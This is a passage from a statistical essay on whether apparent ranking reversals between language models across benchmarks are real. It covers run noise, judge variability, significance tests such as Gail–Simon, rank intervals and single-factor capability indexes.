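where *p* is the average score and *N* is the number of questions. Applied to SWE-bench Verified, the rule makes the reversal in R2E-Gym a little less certain. With *p* near 0.21 and 500 tasks, the total is about 1.8 points. If no more than half of the variance comes from the questions, their share of the standard error is at most 1.3 points, and ten runs don't reduce it. Adding the remaining run noise gives about 1.5 points, so Qwen3-32B's lead of 3.1 at zero is roughly two standard errors. Its lead is secure on these 500 tasks and likely, but not certain, on new ones of the same kind. DeepSWE-preview's loss of 15 points between the two temperatures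 is too large for either kind of noise to explain.

### Thirty questions are very few

Random variation between runs is most misleading on small tests. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested a family of DeepSeek reasoning models on AIME24 and AIME25, which each have 30 competition maths problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test. Single runs of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored from 20.0% to 43.3% on AIME24, or 6 to 13 correct answers.

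Noise on that scale can create what looks like a large reversal between tests out of a single model. These are two of its runs:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd run | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| 12th run | 43.3 | 20.0 |

If the rows had belonged to different models, one would seem to lead by 20 points on the first test and trail by nearly 17 on the second. These two runs are an extreme pair out of 64, but a leaderboard with dozens of models offers just as many chances to find an extreme pair. Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, then repeated the procedure. The two averages differed by at most 1.4 points for all four models on all three tests.

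They also tried 16 fixed seeds, asking each question 16 times with each seed. With some seeds, a smaller model matched or beat a larger one. This is less surprising for the two largest models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters, because their 64-run averages on AIME24 are 69.2% and 71.8%, a gap of less than one question out of 30. Repeating a question with the same seed often added no information. For the smallest model, the score stopped changing after the first attempt in 37 of 48 cases.

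### Rankings that survive a rerun

The order often stays stable in larger or more varied sets of models. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to make 32 scientific programs run faster and scored them by the average share of running time saved. Eight agents each attempted the full set three times on an earlier version of the benchmark. The scores below are percentages.

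| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 |

The same agents finish first, second and last in every round. The agents in third and fourth place swap once, and those in fifth to seventh change order among themselves. Kendall's tau between rounds is 0.79 to 0.86, which means two or three of the 28 pairs switch order.

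The rounds are arbitrary groupings of independent runs, so comparing every run of one agent with every run of another is a stricter check. Hy4-Preview still ranks first and Hy3 last whichever runs are compared. Second place is less secure, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash held it by only 0.3 points in the first round, and its score in that round is lower than GLM-5.3-Flash's in the third.

Scores on individual tasks were much less stable than the totals. The same agent's score on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *SWE-agent* (2024), an older paper, shows this even more clearly. In its six runs of GPT-4 on 300 coding tasks, each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks. But 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run, so the runs must have succeeded on quite different tasks.

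Agents with closer scores are harder to order. On the current version of Accelerate Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% in its first run and Hy4-Preview scored 45.2%. Their standard deviations between runs are 2.5 and 4.4 points, so if the true gap is 2 points, another run of each would put Hy4-Preview ahead about a third of the time. Part of this noise comes from the scoring. When Liu and colleagues rescored 173 unchanged programs from these two agents twice, 10 passed the correctness checks one time and failed the other.

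Language models used as judges add noise of their own. Ayyagari had four judges compare the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model, and repeated the judging ten times at a temperature of zero. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two repeats disagreed on about 5% of verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. The judge changed its verdict at least once in one comparison in eight. These changes had little effect on the ranking. The same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten repeats, although two Llama models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of them.

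The top model never changed for any of the four judges, but lower places changed for some. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of repeats. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts between repeats, but its top five changed in more than a third of the pairs, because two models were so nearly tied for fifth place that very little noise could swap them.

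Ayyagari kept the ten models' answers fixed and repeated only the judging, so a full rerun would vary more. Replacing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, though some long answers had been cut off, which may have affected these figures. As with temperature, averaging more repeats with one judge won't reproduce the order that another judge gives.

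### When a user needs the right answer every time

Averaging over runs finds the model with the highest expected score, which is not always the model a user wants. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another has a 70% chance on every task. The second model has the higher average. But if each task requires four correct answers in a row, the first model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the second on about 24%. More runs would not remove this reversal, because the average measures how often a model is correct, while the second measure also depends on whether it solves the same tasks each time.

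*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models from leading developers. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the different prompts in a family, the average fell to 86%.

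Independent errors would account for most of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. If the errors had all come from a few families that the models always failed, the consistency score would have stayed close to 97%. So the errors must be scattered, as they would be with run noise, although differences between the prompts in a family also contribute.

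Requiring consistency also separates models that look almost equal. The five best models score within 2 points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. For a user who can't check every answer, this difference in consistency matters much more than the difference in average score.

### Which reversals noise can explain

Wang's rule of thumb roughly estimates how often noise puts two models in the wrong order. The table shows the chance that the weaker model scores higher when each model answers every question once and both score around 50%.

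| Questions in the test | True lead of 2 points | True lead of 5 points | True lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 29% | 14% |
| 100 | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 500 | 19% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A false reversal occurs when two models appear in the wrong order on one test and the right order on the other. If one model truly leads another by 5 points on both coding and maths, and each test has 100 questions, the measured order will differ between the tests about 27% of the time. With 500 questions in each test, it will differ between 2% and 3% of the time.

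Noise could therefore explain many swaps between neighbouring models on published leaderboards, and some larger swaps on small tests. For example, luck may have contributed to Gemini 4 Neon's first place in biology and to the opposite weaknesses of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reworded theorems, since both results come from small groups of items.

Noise is a poor explanation for big changes in rank on large tests. To fall from first place to last in a rerun of Accelerate Bench, Hy4-Preview would have to lose 24 points relative to Hy3, about six times the standard deviation of the gap between them. Noise can't explain MiniMax-M1's rise to first place in maths either.

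Temperature can cause a large reversal even on a large test, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, and more runs at the same temperature won't reveal it. It can also create a false reversal between two kinds of work if testers use different settings for each. For example, a model like DeepSWE-preview could be better than Qwen3-32B at both coding and maths when both run at their recommended temperatures. If one team tested coding at those temperatures and another tested maths at zero, the combined scores could show the first model ahead on coding but behind on maths.

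## How to test whether a reversal is real

When model A leads model B on coding but trails it on maths, the reversal is real only if A is truly better at coding and B at maths. A test therefore has to check whether either gap could be due to chance, and its result depends on the gap with the weaker evidence.

### Why one reliable lead is not enough

A common shortcut is to test each category separately and compare the results. A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if two equal models would produce one at least that large in no more than 5% of tests. If A's lead on coding is significant and the gap on maths is not, this does not show that A is better only at coding. The maths gap may have missed significance because it is small or because the maths test has too few questions.

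Suppose A truly leads by 5 points on both coding and maths, but the coding test has 2,000 questions and the maths test has 100. With scores near 50%, Wang's rule of thumb puts the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) at about 1.1 points on coding and 5 points on maths. A tester will nearly always detect A's lead on coding but will miss it on maths about three times in four, so A will usually appear to be ahead only on coding, even though its true lead is the same on both.

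Medical researchers make the same mistake with groups of patients. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns that a significant benefit in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the treatment works differently in the two, because tests within small groups usually have little chance of detecting a benefit. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*, show that if both effects exist but only one is large enough to detect, the rate of false conclusions from this shortcut can approach 100%.

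The standard remedy is an interaction test, which checks whether the two gaps differ from each other. As *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* explains, the test assumes that the effect is the same size in every group and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This prevents the error in the example, but the test can also give a significant result when both gaps favor the same model and differ only in size, which is not a reversal.

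### The Gail–Simon test

Gail and Simon also devised a test for whether the better of two treatments depends on the patient. It works equally well for two models and two task categories. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be A's measured lead over B in each category, with a minus sign where A trails, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard errors of those gaps. The test statistic is

$$T=\min\left(\frac{d_1^2}{s_1^2},\ \frac{d_2^2}{s_2^2}\right)$$

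if the two gaps have opposite signs, and zero if they don't. A large value is evidence against the null hypothesis, which is that the true gaps do not have opposite signs.

The p-value is the highest probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Hudson and Shojaie give it as half the probability that the square of a draw from the standard bell curve (a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom) exceeds *T*. The p-value falls below 5% when *T* exceeds about 2.71.

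Since 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the test passes only if each lead is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. That is also the 5% threshold for a one-sided test, which tests for a lead in only one direction. The Gail–Simon test therefore amounts to requiring two one-sided tests to pass, one for A being better at coding and one for B being better at maths.

Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, show that testing for a reversal normally doesn't require a stricter threshold for each of the two tests, because a claim of reversal needs both to succeed. Running two tests usually calls for a stricter threshold because either one could produce a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here would raise the threshold from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors. In the worst case for a reversal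 test, one lead is real and very large and the other true gap is zero. The large lead always passes, so a false alarm occurs whenever the other measured gap is more than 1.645 standard errors in the opposite direction, which happens 5% of the time. If both true gaps are zero, a false alarm requires both measured gaps to pass the threshold in opposite directions, which happens only 0.5% of the time.

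The threshold of 1.645 fails if the errors in the two gaps have a strong negative correlation, below about −0.75 by the calculations of Miller and colleagues. This is rarely a problem for raw benchmark scores, because categories with separate questions normally have independent errors. But a tester can create such a correlation by subtracting each model's average from its scores before comparing categories. If A leads by 10 points on coding and by 4 on maths, subtracting its average lead of 7 leaves gaps of +3 and −3, which look like a reversal. With two equally weighted categories, the adjusted gaps are always equal and opposite, so the test must use the raw gaps.

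Two other methods look simpler but are less reliable. One multiplies the gaps together and tests whether the product is negative. The product doesn't follow a bell curve when either gap is near zero, and Miller and colleagues show that the usual approximation can be poor even when one true gap is two standard errors from zero. The other is a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and counts how often the two gaps have opposite signs. The bootstrap is valid if the errors are independent, though it detects fewer reversals than the Gail–Simon test. Its false-alarm rate can take almost any value if the errors are correlated.

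### A worked example

Suppose models A and B each answer 200 coding questions and 200 maths questions once, and both score near 50%. The gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest add equally to both scores.

| | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 31 questions | 20 questions |
| Only B is right | 19 questions | 30 questions |
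| A's lead | +6 points | −5 points |

Wang's rule gives each gap a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 points. A tester who has the marks for each question can calculate it more directly as the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of questions, which here is $\sqrt{50}/200$, also about 3.5 points.

A leads on coding by 1.70 standard errors, and B leads on maths by 1.41. The squares of these leads are about 2.9 and 2.0. The smaller is below the threshold of 2.71, so the test does not find a significant reversal (p = 0.08). A's lead on coding is significant in its own one-sided test, but B's lead on maths is not.

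The same data would pass an interaction test. The two gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of 5 points, so the p-value is about 3%. A tester could fairly report that A's advantage depends on the task, but not that B is better at maths.

More runs might settle the matter. Wang's results on MATH500 imply that run noise typically makes up at least four fifths of the variance, which is the square of the standard error. If that share also holds here, the variance of 12.5 consists of 10 from run noise and 2.5 from question noise. Averaging *k* runs gives a standard error of

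$$\sqrt{2.5+\frac{10}{k}}$$

Averaging four runs reduces the standard error of each gap to about 2.2 points. If the average gaps are still +6 and −5, the squared ratios of gap to standard error rise to 7.2 and 5.0, and the reversal passes the test with a p-value of about 1%.

If luck inflated the gaps in the first run, they will shrink with more runs. The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the test passes raises the false-alarm rate.

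The standard error can't fall below 1.6 points without new questions, however many runs the tester averages. Adding questions is also more efficient, because it reduces both kinds of noise. A single run on 500 questions per category would be as precise as four runs on 200, and would take 500 answers per model and category instead of 800. Repeated runs, however, avoid the work of writing 300 more questions.

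The easiest improvement is to compare the models question by question. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for models that score about 50%. If an analyst ignores which questions each model got right, the gap between two models has to be about 11 points to be significant. A paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each question, lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

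### When the reversal was picked from a large table

The 5% false-alarm rate applies when the tester chooses the models and categories before seeing the scores. But people usually find reversals by scanning a table for the most striking ones. A large table will contain striking reversals even if every model is equally good at everything.

Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate in a topic with its win rate elsewhere and expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard errors. Even if there were no real differences between topics, about 0.27% of z-scores would be above 3 or below −3, or about eight of the 2,809 combinations of model and topic. The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at about 4.3 in either direction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole table below 5%.

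MiniMax-M1's maths result passes easily, with a z-score above 8, but the evidence is thinner for finer topics within maths. The model won 95% of its votes on algebra questions (z = 5.43) and 92% on advanced number theory (z = 4.16). With 400 fine topics, there are 21,200 combinations of model and topic, which raises the threshold to about 4.7, so only algebra passes. This threshold is harsh for number theory, because the model's strong overall maths result was already a reason to look there. But z-scores for fine topics are also less accurate, because each combination has only about nine decisive votes on average.

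Even a z-score of 8 doesn't establish a reversal, because it only compares MiniMax-M1 with itself. A model that wins 20% of its votes in most topics and 35% in one is unusually good at that topic by its own standard, but it may still rank last there. Testing for a reversal requires a second model and the gap between the two models in each of two topics.

Suppose a rival wins 70% of 168 decisive votes in maths, the same number as MiniMax-M1 received. MiniMax-M1's win rate of 82% is 12 points higher, or about 2.6 standard errors, so it passes the threshold of 1.645. The rival's lead in the other topics would be easier to confirm, because models in this dataset average about 3,700 decisive votes each. With that many, a lead of 5 points is about four standard errors. This pair would therefore pass the Gail–Simon test if the tester had chosen the rival in advance. If the tester had picked the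 rival from all 52 after seeing the maths results, the maths lead would have to exceed about 3.1 standard errors, and it would fail. (This ignores any difference in the strength of their opponents.)

Categories need to be chosen with the same care. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six language models mark the same software work on 55 tasks, with the prompts in eight languages. Their scores measure how generously a model marked, not how well it judged, but the same statistics apply. They counted a reversal only when the gap was significant in each direction, and found reversals in 7 of the 15 pairs of models. In the largest, GPT-4o's marks averaged 35.63 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.25 points lower in Spanish.

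For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues tested the two languages that showed the strongest reversal. They corrected for testing 15 pairs, but not for picking the languages from the same data. Suppose one model is far ahead in one language and level with its rival in the other seven. If the errors are independent, the chance that the rival appears significantly ahead in at least one of those seven is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A cautious correction is to multiply the published p-values by eight, the number of languages. Five of the seven reversals remain significant at the 5% level, including the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The exceptions are DeepSeek's reversals with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

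Gail and Simon's full test handles more than two categories. It adds up the squared standardized gaps in the categories where A leads, does the same where B leads, and compares the smaller sum with a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of categories, from 2.71 for two to 4.23 for three and 6.50 for five. The test can lose power when there are many categories. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) improved several alternative tests in simulations by discarding the categories whose gaps point clearly away from the effect in question and adjusting for their removal.

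Passing the full test shows that A and B reverse somewhere, but doesn't identify the categories. The method in *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) might show, for example, that A truly leads in at least 12 categories and B in at least 5, and identify some of them. The chance that any of these statements is wrong is at most 5% if the errors in different categories are independent.

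A simpler protection is to split the questions in half at random. The tester uses one half to pick the models and categories that show the most interesting reversal, then tests only that reversal on the other half, where the ordinary threshold of 2.71 applies. The test uses only half the data, but it also gives a fairer estimate of the reversal's size. The gaps in the first half are probably inflated, because the tester chose them for being large.

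### Rank intervals

Testing pairs one at a time becomes unwieldy on a leaderboard with dozens of models. A rank interval instead gives the range of places that one model could hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to build one from paired comparisons:

1. Test each pair of models in both directions, to see whether the first is reliably better than the second and whether the second is reliably better than the first.
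2. For each model, correct for the number of rivals.
3. Count the rivals that are reliably better and those that are reliably worse. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of better rivals. Its worst possible place is the total number of models minus the number of worse rivals.

The second step uses Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. Suppose A has the highest score of five models, and the p-values for its leads over the other four are 0.001, 0.007, 0.020 and 0.300. A 95% interval allows an error rate of 5%, half of it for each end. Holm's method therefore compares the smallest p-value with 0.025/4, the next with 0.025/3 and the third with 0.025/2, and stops at the first failure. The first two pass, but 0.020 is above 0.0125, so A is reliably better than only two rivals. No rival is reliably better than A, so the interval for A's rank runs from 1st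 to 3rd.

These intervals have a 95% guarantee for each model separately. Someone who picks a model because it came first needs intervals that hold for all the models at once. To get them, the tester applies Holm's correction to all the comparisons together (210 for 15 models), which makes the intervals wider.

Some analysts also use a bootstrap, re-ranking the models on many resampled sets of data. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that this works poorly when some models are truly equal. Bootstrap rank intervals that should have been right at least 95% of the time were right only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from pairwise tests.

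#### MMLU with subjects as a sample

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the pairwise method to 15 models on MMLU. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, each in 100 different wordings, which comes to 570,000 answers per model. They then calculated rank intervals from the same average scores in three ways, changing only the unit that counted as one independent observation.

| Unit of observation | Number of units | Result |
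|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Clear order |
| Wording, averaged over all subjects | 100 | Similarly clear order |
| Subject, averaged over all its questions and wordings | 57 | Overlapping intervals; three models could be fourth |

The order is less certain across subjects than across wordings because the models' relative scores vary more from subject to subject, not because there are fewer subjects. The order stayed clear when the researchers used only 57 wordings. So an order that looks certain on these exact questions is much less certain in a subject outside MMLU.

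The contrast probably overstates the effect of subjects, though. A hundred wordings of the same question are not independent, so the first analysis may understate the standard error by a factor of up to ten. Some of the variation between subjects is also noise from the choice of questions, because each subject has only 100. Real reversals between subjects would produce overlapping intervals like these, but the overlap doesn't show that any particular pair of models reverses.

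Many subjects barely separate the models. In clinical knowledge, the intervals divided the models into several distinct groups, but in virology nearly all the models were indistinguishable. Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative, meaning that at least 14 of the 15 models could be in the top three. A change in the models' order between one of these subjects and any other is weak evidence of a reversal.

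With enough data, a test can also detect gaps that are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the analysis, counting a model as better only if its lead was reliably above 2 points. The intervals then overlapped in all three versions, including the one with 570,000 answers.

A test for reversals can include the same margin. After four runs in the worked example, A's 6-point lead exceeds the margin by 1.8 standard errors and passes, but B's 5-point lead exceeds it by only 1.3 and fails. The reversal is probably real, but it may be too small to affect a buyer's choice.

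#### Rank intervals from Arena votes

If a model's rank intervals in two categories don't overlap, its rank has reliably changed. At least one other model must have switched order with it, but the intervals don't show which. Two 95% intervals are both correct at least 90% of the time, so a stricter test would use 97.5% intervals to raise that minimum to 95%. A reversal is still possible when the intervals overlap, because the Gail–Simon test can detect a reversal between two models even if neither model's rank has clearly changed.

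*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) gives rank intervals for ten models, calculated using Arena's ten task labels and the votes that Jung and colleagues had sorted by topic. Most of the intervals are wide. Alibaba's Qwen-Max ranks first on prompts with only the maths label, but its interval runs from 1st to 7th.

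The clearest reversal is between two combinations of labels, one for complex coding and one for creative work. The table gives each model's estimated rank, with its 95% interval in brackets.

| Model | Complex coding | Creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 2nd (1st to 3rd) | 9th (4th to 10th) |
| Grok 4 | 10th (10th only) | 1st (1st only) |

Qwen-Max is clearly ahead on complex coding and Grok 4 is clearly ahead on creative work, so this meets the requirement for a reliable lead in each direction. Grok 4 also moves from last place to first, which is much better evidence of an extreme move than its last place in Afro-Asiatic languages.

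But the result depends on how the researchers combined the labels. Their method assumes that each label raises or lowers a model's rating by a fixed amount, whatever other labels the prompt has. On prompts with only the code label, it puts Grok 4 in 5th place, with an interval from 3rd to 8th. The model comes last on complex coding only after the method adds up the effects of six labels. If the effects don't simply add up, the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. Votes on new prompts of each kind would be a more direct check.

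### What a failed test means

The Gail–Simon test misses many real reversals because it requires both leads to be statistically significant. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the power is 80% for each lead and the errors are independent, the test detects both leads only 64% of the time. Detecting 80% of reversals requires 89% power for each lead.

The table shows roughly how many questions per category this requires if A truly leads on one category and B leads by the same amount on the other. It assumes that scores are near 50% and that, as in the worked example, run noise makes up four fifths of the variance.

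| True lead in each direction | One run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,200 | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 840 | 340 |
| 10 points | 210 | 84 |

Few benchmarks have 5,200 questions in each category, so most real reversals between closely matched models will go undetected. If the true gaps in the worked example are +6 and −5, the test has a 21% chance of detecting the reversal after one run and about a 61% chance after four.

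Medical statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the Gail–Simon test and a common alternative as biased and not very powerful. "Biased" here means that the test is less likely to detect some real reversals than to report a reversal in some cases where there is none. Miller and colleagues constructed an unbiased test but advise against using it because it can indicate a reversal when both measured gaps are almost zero.

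A failed test therefore doesn't show that the order is the same in both categories. To show that, A would have to pass a one-sided test on coding and another on maths. There are three possible conclusions: the order reverses, it stays the same, or the data can't show which. Heller and Solari cite a similar argument by the statistician John Tukey, who held that two effects always differ in some decimal place, so researchers should ask whether they can be confident of the direction and answer "up", "down" or "uncertain".

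After one run in the worked example, the test shows that A is better at coding but is inconclusive on maths. The 90% confidence interval for the maths gap runs from A ahead by about 1 point to B ahead by about 11. A buyer who reads the inconclusive result as proof that A is at least as good as B at maths could be choosing a model that scores about 11 points lower.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues found the same kind of uncertainty in older Arena votes on five models. The estimated ranking changed as prompts became longer. For the shortest prompts, one version of GPT-4 was reliably first and the small open model Vicuna-7b reliably last. Above 1,127 tokens, each of the five models could rank anywhere from first to last. The votes provide too little evidence to rank the models on long prompts, which doesn't mean the models are equally good at them.

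## How far one general ability explains the scores, and why the rest differs

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so reversals are exceptions. A single number for each model can predict many of its scores fairly accurately, but it can't account for a true reversal, and it is least reliable for choosing between models of similar strength.

### The case for a single number

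Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median Spearman correlation across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the order of models on a maths test almost as well as another maths test would.

Researchers have found much the same in other data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines 156 models on 10 benchmarks and finds that one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variance in their scores. *Messier* (2026) estimates a single ability for each model from AI agents' individual attempts at tasks instead of benchmark totals. Its ranking of 74 models has a 0.84 correlation with their ranking on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

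A good summary number should also predict results that didn't go into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated one capability score per model from 1,324 results, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and compared it with each model's time horizon, which measures how long people need for the tasks the model can complete. The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same comparison, and the median benchmark explained 62%. Six explained more than the combined score, but each had data on at most 13 models.

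So for a task that no benchmark covers, the model with the highest overall score is a sensible first choice.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

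$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, its value on the index, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, $\alpha_b$, controls how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The table shows expected scores on two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

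| Model's index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Software estimates these capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Models tested on many benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. If models known to be strong score only 30% on a new benchmark, its estimated difficulty is high, and another model that scores 30% on it gets a higher capability estimate than it would for the same score on an easier benchmark. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

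In the 2025 version of the method, Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so it would probably explain less of the variation in new ones.

### Why one ability can't produce a true reversal

Under this formula, a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, and the slope affects only the size of its lead. A model at 150 leads a model at 140 by 20 points on WeirdML and by 47 on ARC-AGI.

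The exact shape of the curve doesn't matter. Let $f_b(C)$ be the expected score on benchmark *b* of a model with ability *C*, and suppose only that it rises with *C*. Then

$$C_A>C_B \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_b(C_A)>f_b(C_B)\ \text{ for every benchmark } b$$

Suppose model A is truly better at coding and model B is truly better at maths. If one shared ability determined both scores, A would need more of it to do better at coding and B would need more of it to do better at maths, which is impossible. A single true reversal therefore proves that something else affects the scores. A second ability could cause a reversal, but so could one model's refusal to answer biology questions, or a temperature that suits only one of the models.

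A table with no ranking reversals could come from one underlying ability or from developers improving many unrelated skills at the same pace, so the lack of reversals doesn't prove that a single ability explains the scores.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field.

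Epoch AI also measures how far a model's results in one domain depart from what a single general score would predict. Its method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed but re-estimates the model's capability from its scores in that domain alone, such as maths. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160.

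GPT-6 Astra's indexes of 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering are therefore six points apart on a common scale. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 167 and WeirdML's slope, a model at 170 should score 56% and one at 164 should score 44%. With ARC-AGI's slope, they should score 65% and 35%.

### How much room a correlation of 0.73 leaves

A correlation of 0.73 sounds high, but it is compatible with many reversals. As an illustration, suppose that scores on two benchmarks are bivariate normal, which means that each set of scores follows a bell curve and the two rise together along a straight line with random scatter. A Spearman correlation of 0.73 then corresponds to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of

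$$r=2\sin\left(\frac{\pi\times 0.73}{6}\right)\approx 0.746$$

For two models picked at random, the gap on one benchmark and the gap on the other also have a correlation of *r*. The chance that these gaps have opposite signs is

$$P(\text{swap})=\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}\approx 0.23$$

Among 20 models, that would be about 44 of the 190 pairs. If the two benchmarks were unrelated, it would be half. The table shows the same calculation for the other correlations that Epoch AI reports.

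| Comparison | Rank correlation | Chance that two random models swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks in the same category | 0.79 | 20% |
| Any two benchmarks | 0.73 | 23% |
| Two benchmarks in different categories | 0.68 | 25% |
| The index and a typical benchmark | 0.90 | 14% |
| The index and the benchmark that agrees with it least | 0.46 | 34% |

The chance of a swap is 20% between two benchmarks in the same category of work and 25% between benchmarks in different categories. Most of the disagreement between a coding benchmark and a maths benchmark therefore can't be due to the difference between coding and maths, because it would also appear between two coding benchmarks. Some of it is measurement noise.

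The last two rows probably understate the disagreement, because each benchmark helps determine the index it is compared with. The index also excludes rankings based on Elo ratings, because it uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, and Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks leans towards maths and reasoning. The quality of a model's writing may therefore follow its index less closely than these figures suggest.

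Two models picked at random may differ greatly in strength, but a buyer is usually choosing between close rivals. Under the same assumptions, the chance that two models swap places on the second benchmark depends heavily on the gap between them on the first, measured here in standard deviations of the models' scores.

| Gap on the first benchmark | Chance of the opposite order on the second |
|---|---|
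| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 6% |

When two models score a quarter of a standard deviation apart on one benchmark, their order predicts which will score higher on another only slightly better than a coin toss.

Including both old and new models also raises the correlation between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any test would put those two in the same order.

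Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated this effect for 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed each model's distance above or below it. With the trend removed, the share of variance that one factor could explain fell from 90% to 77%. Those shares imply average correlations between benchmarks of about 0.87 and 0.71, so the chance of a swap rises from 16% to 25%. Even the lower share is well above the 40% to 60% that a single factor typically explains in human intelligence tests.

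### One large component and one small one

Shares of variance like these usually come from principal component analysis, which replaces the columns of a score table with weighted sums of those columns. The first component uses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with a limit on the total size of the weights. Each later component does the same but must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

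When two benchmarks are on the same scale and have a positive correlation *r*, the first component is the sum of a model's two scores and the second is the difference between them. These components explain (1 + *r*)/2 and (1 − *r*)/2 of the variance, or 87% and 13% if *r* is 0.746. Two models swap ranks between the benchmarks exactly when they differ more on the second component than on the first. The second component can therefore reverse the order of two models that are nearly level on the first, even though it explains only 13% of the variance.

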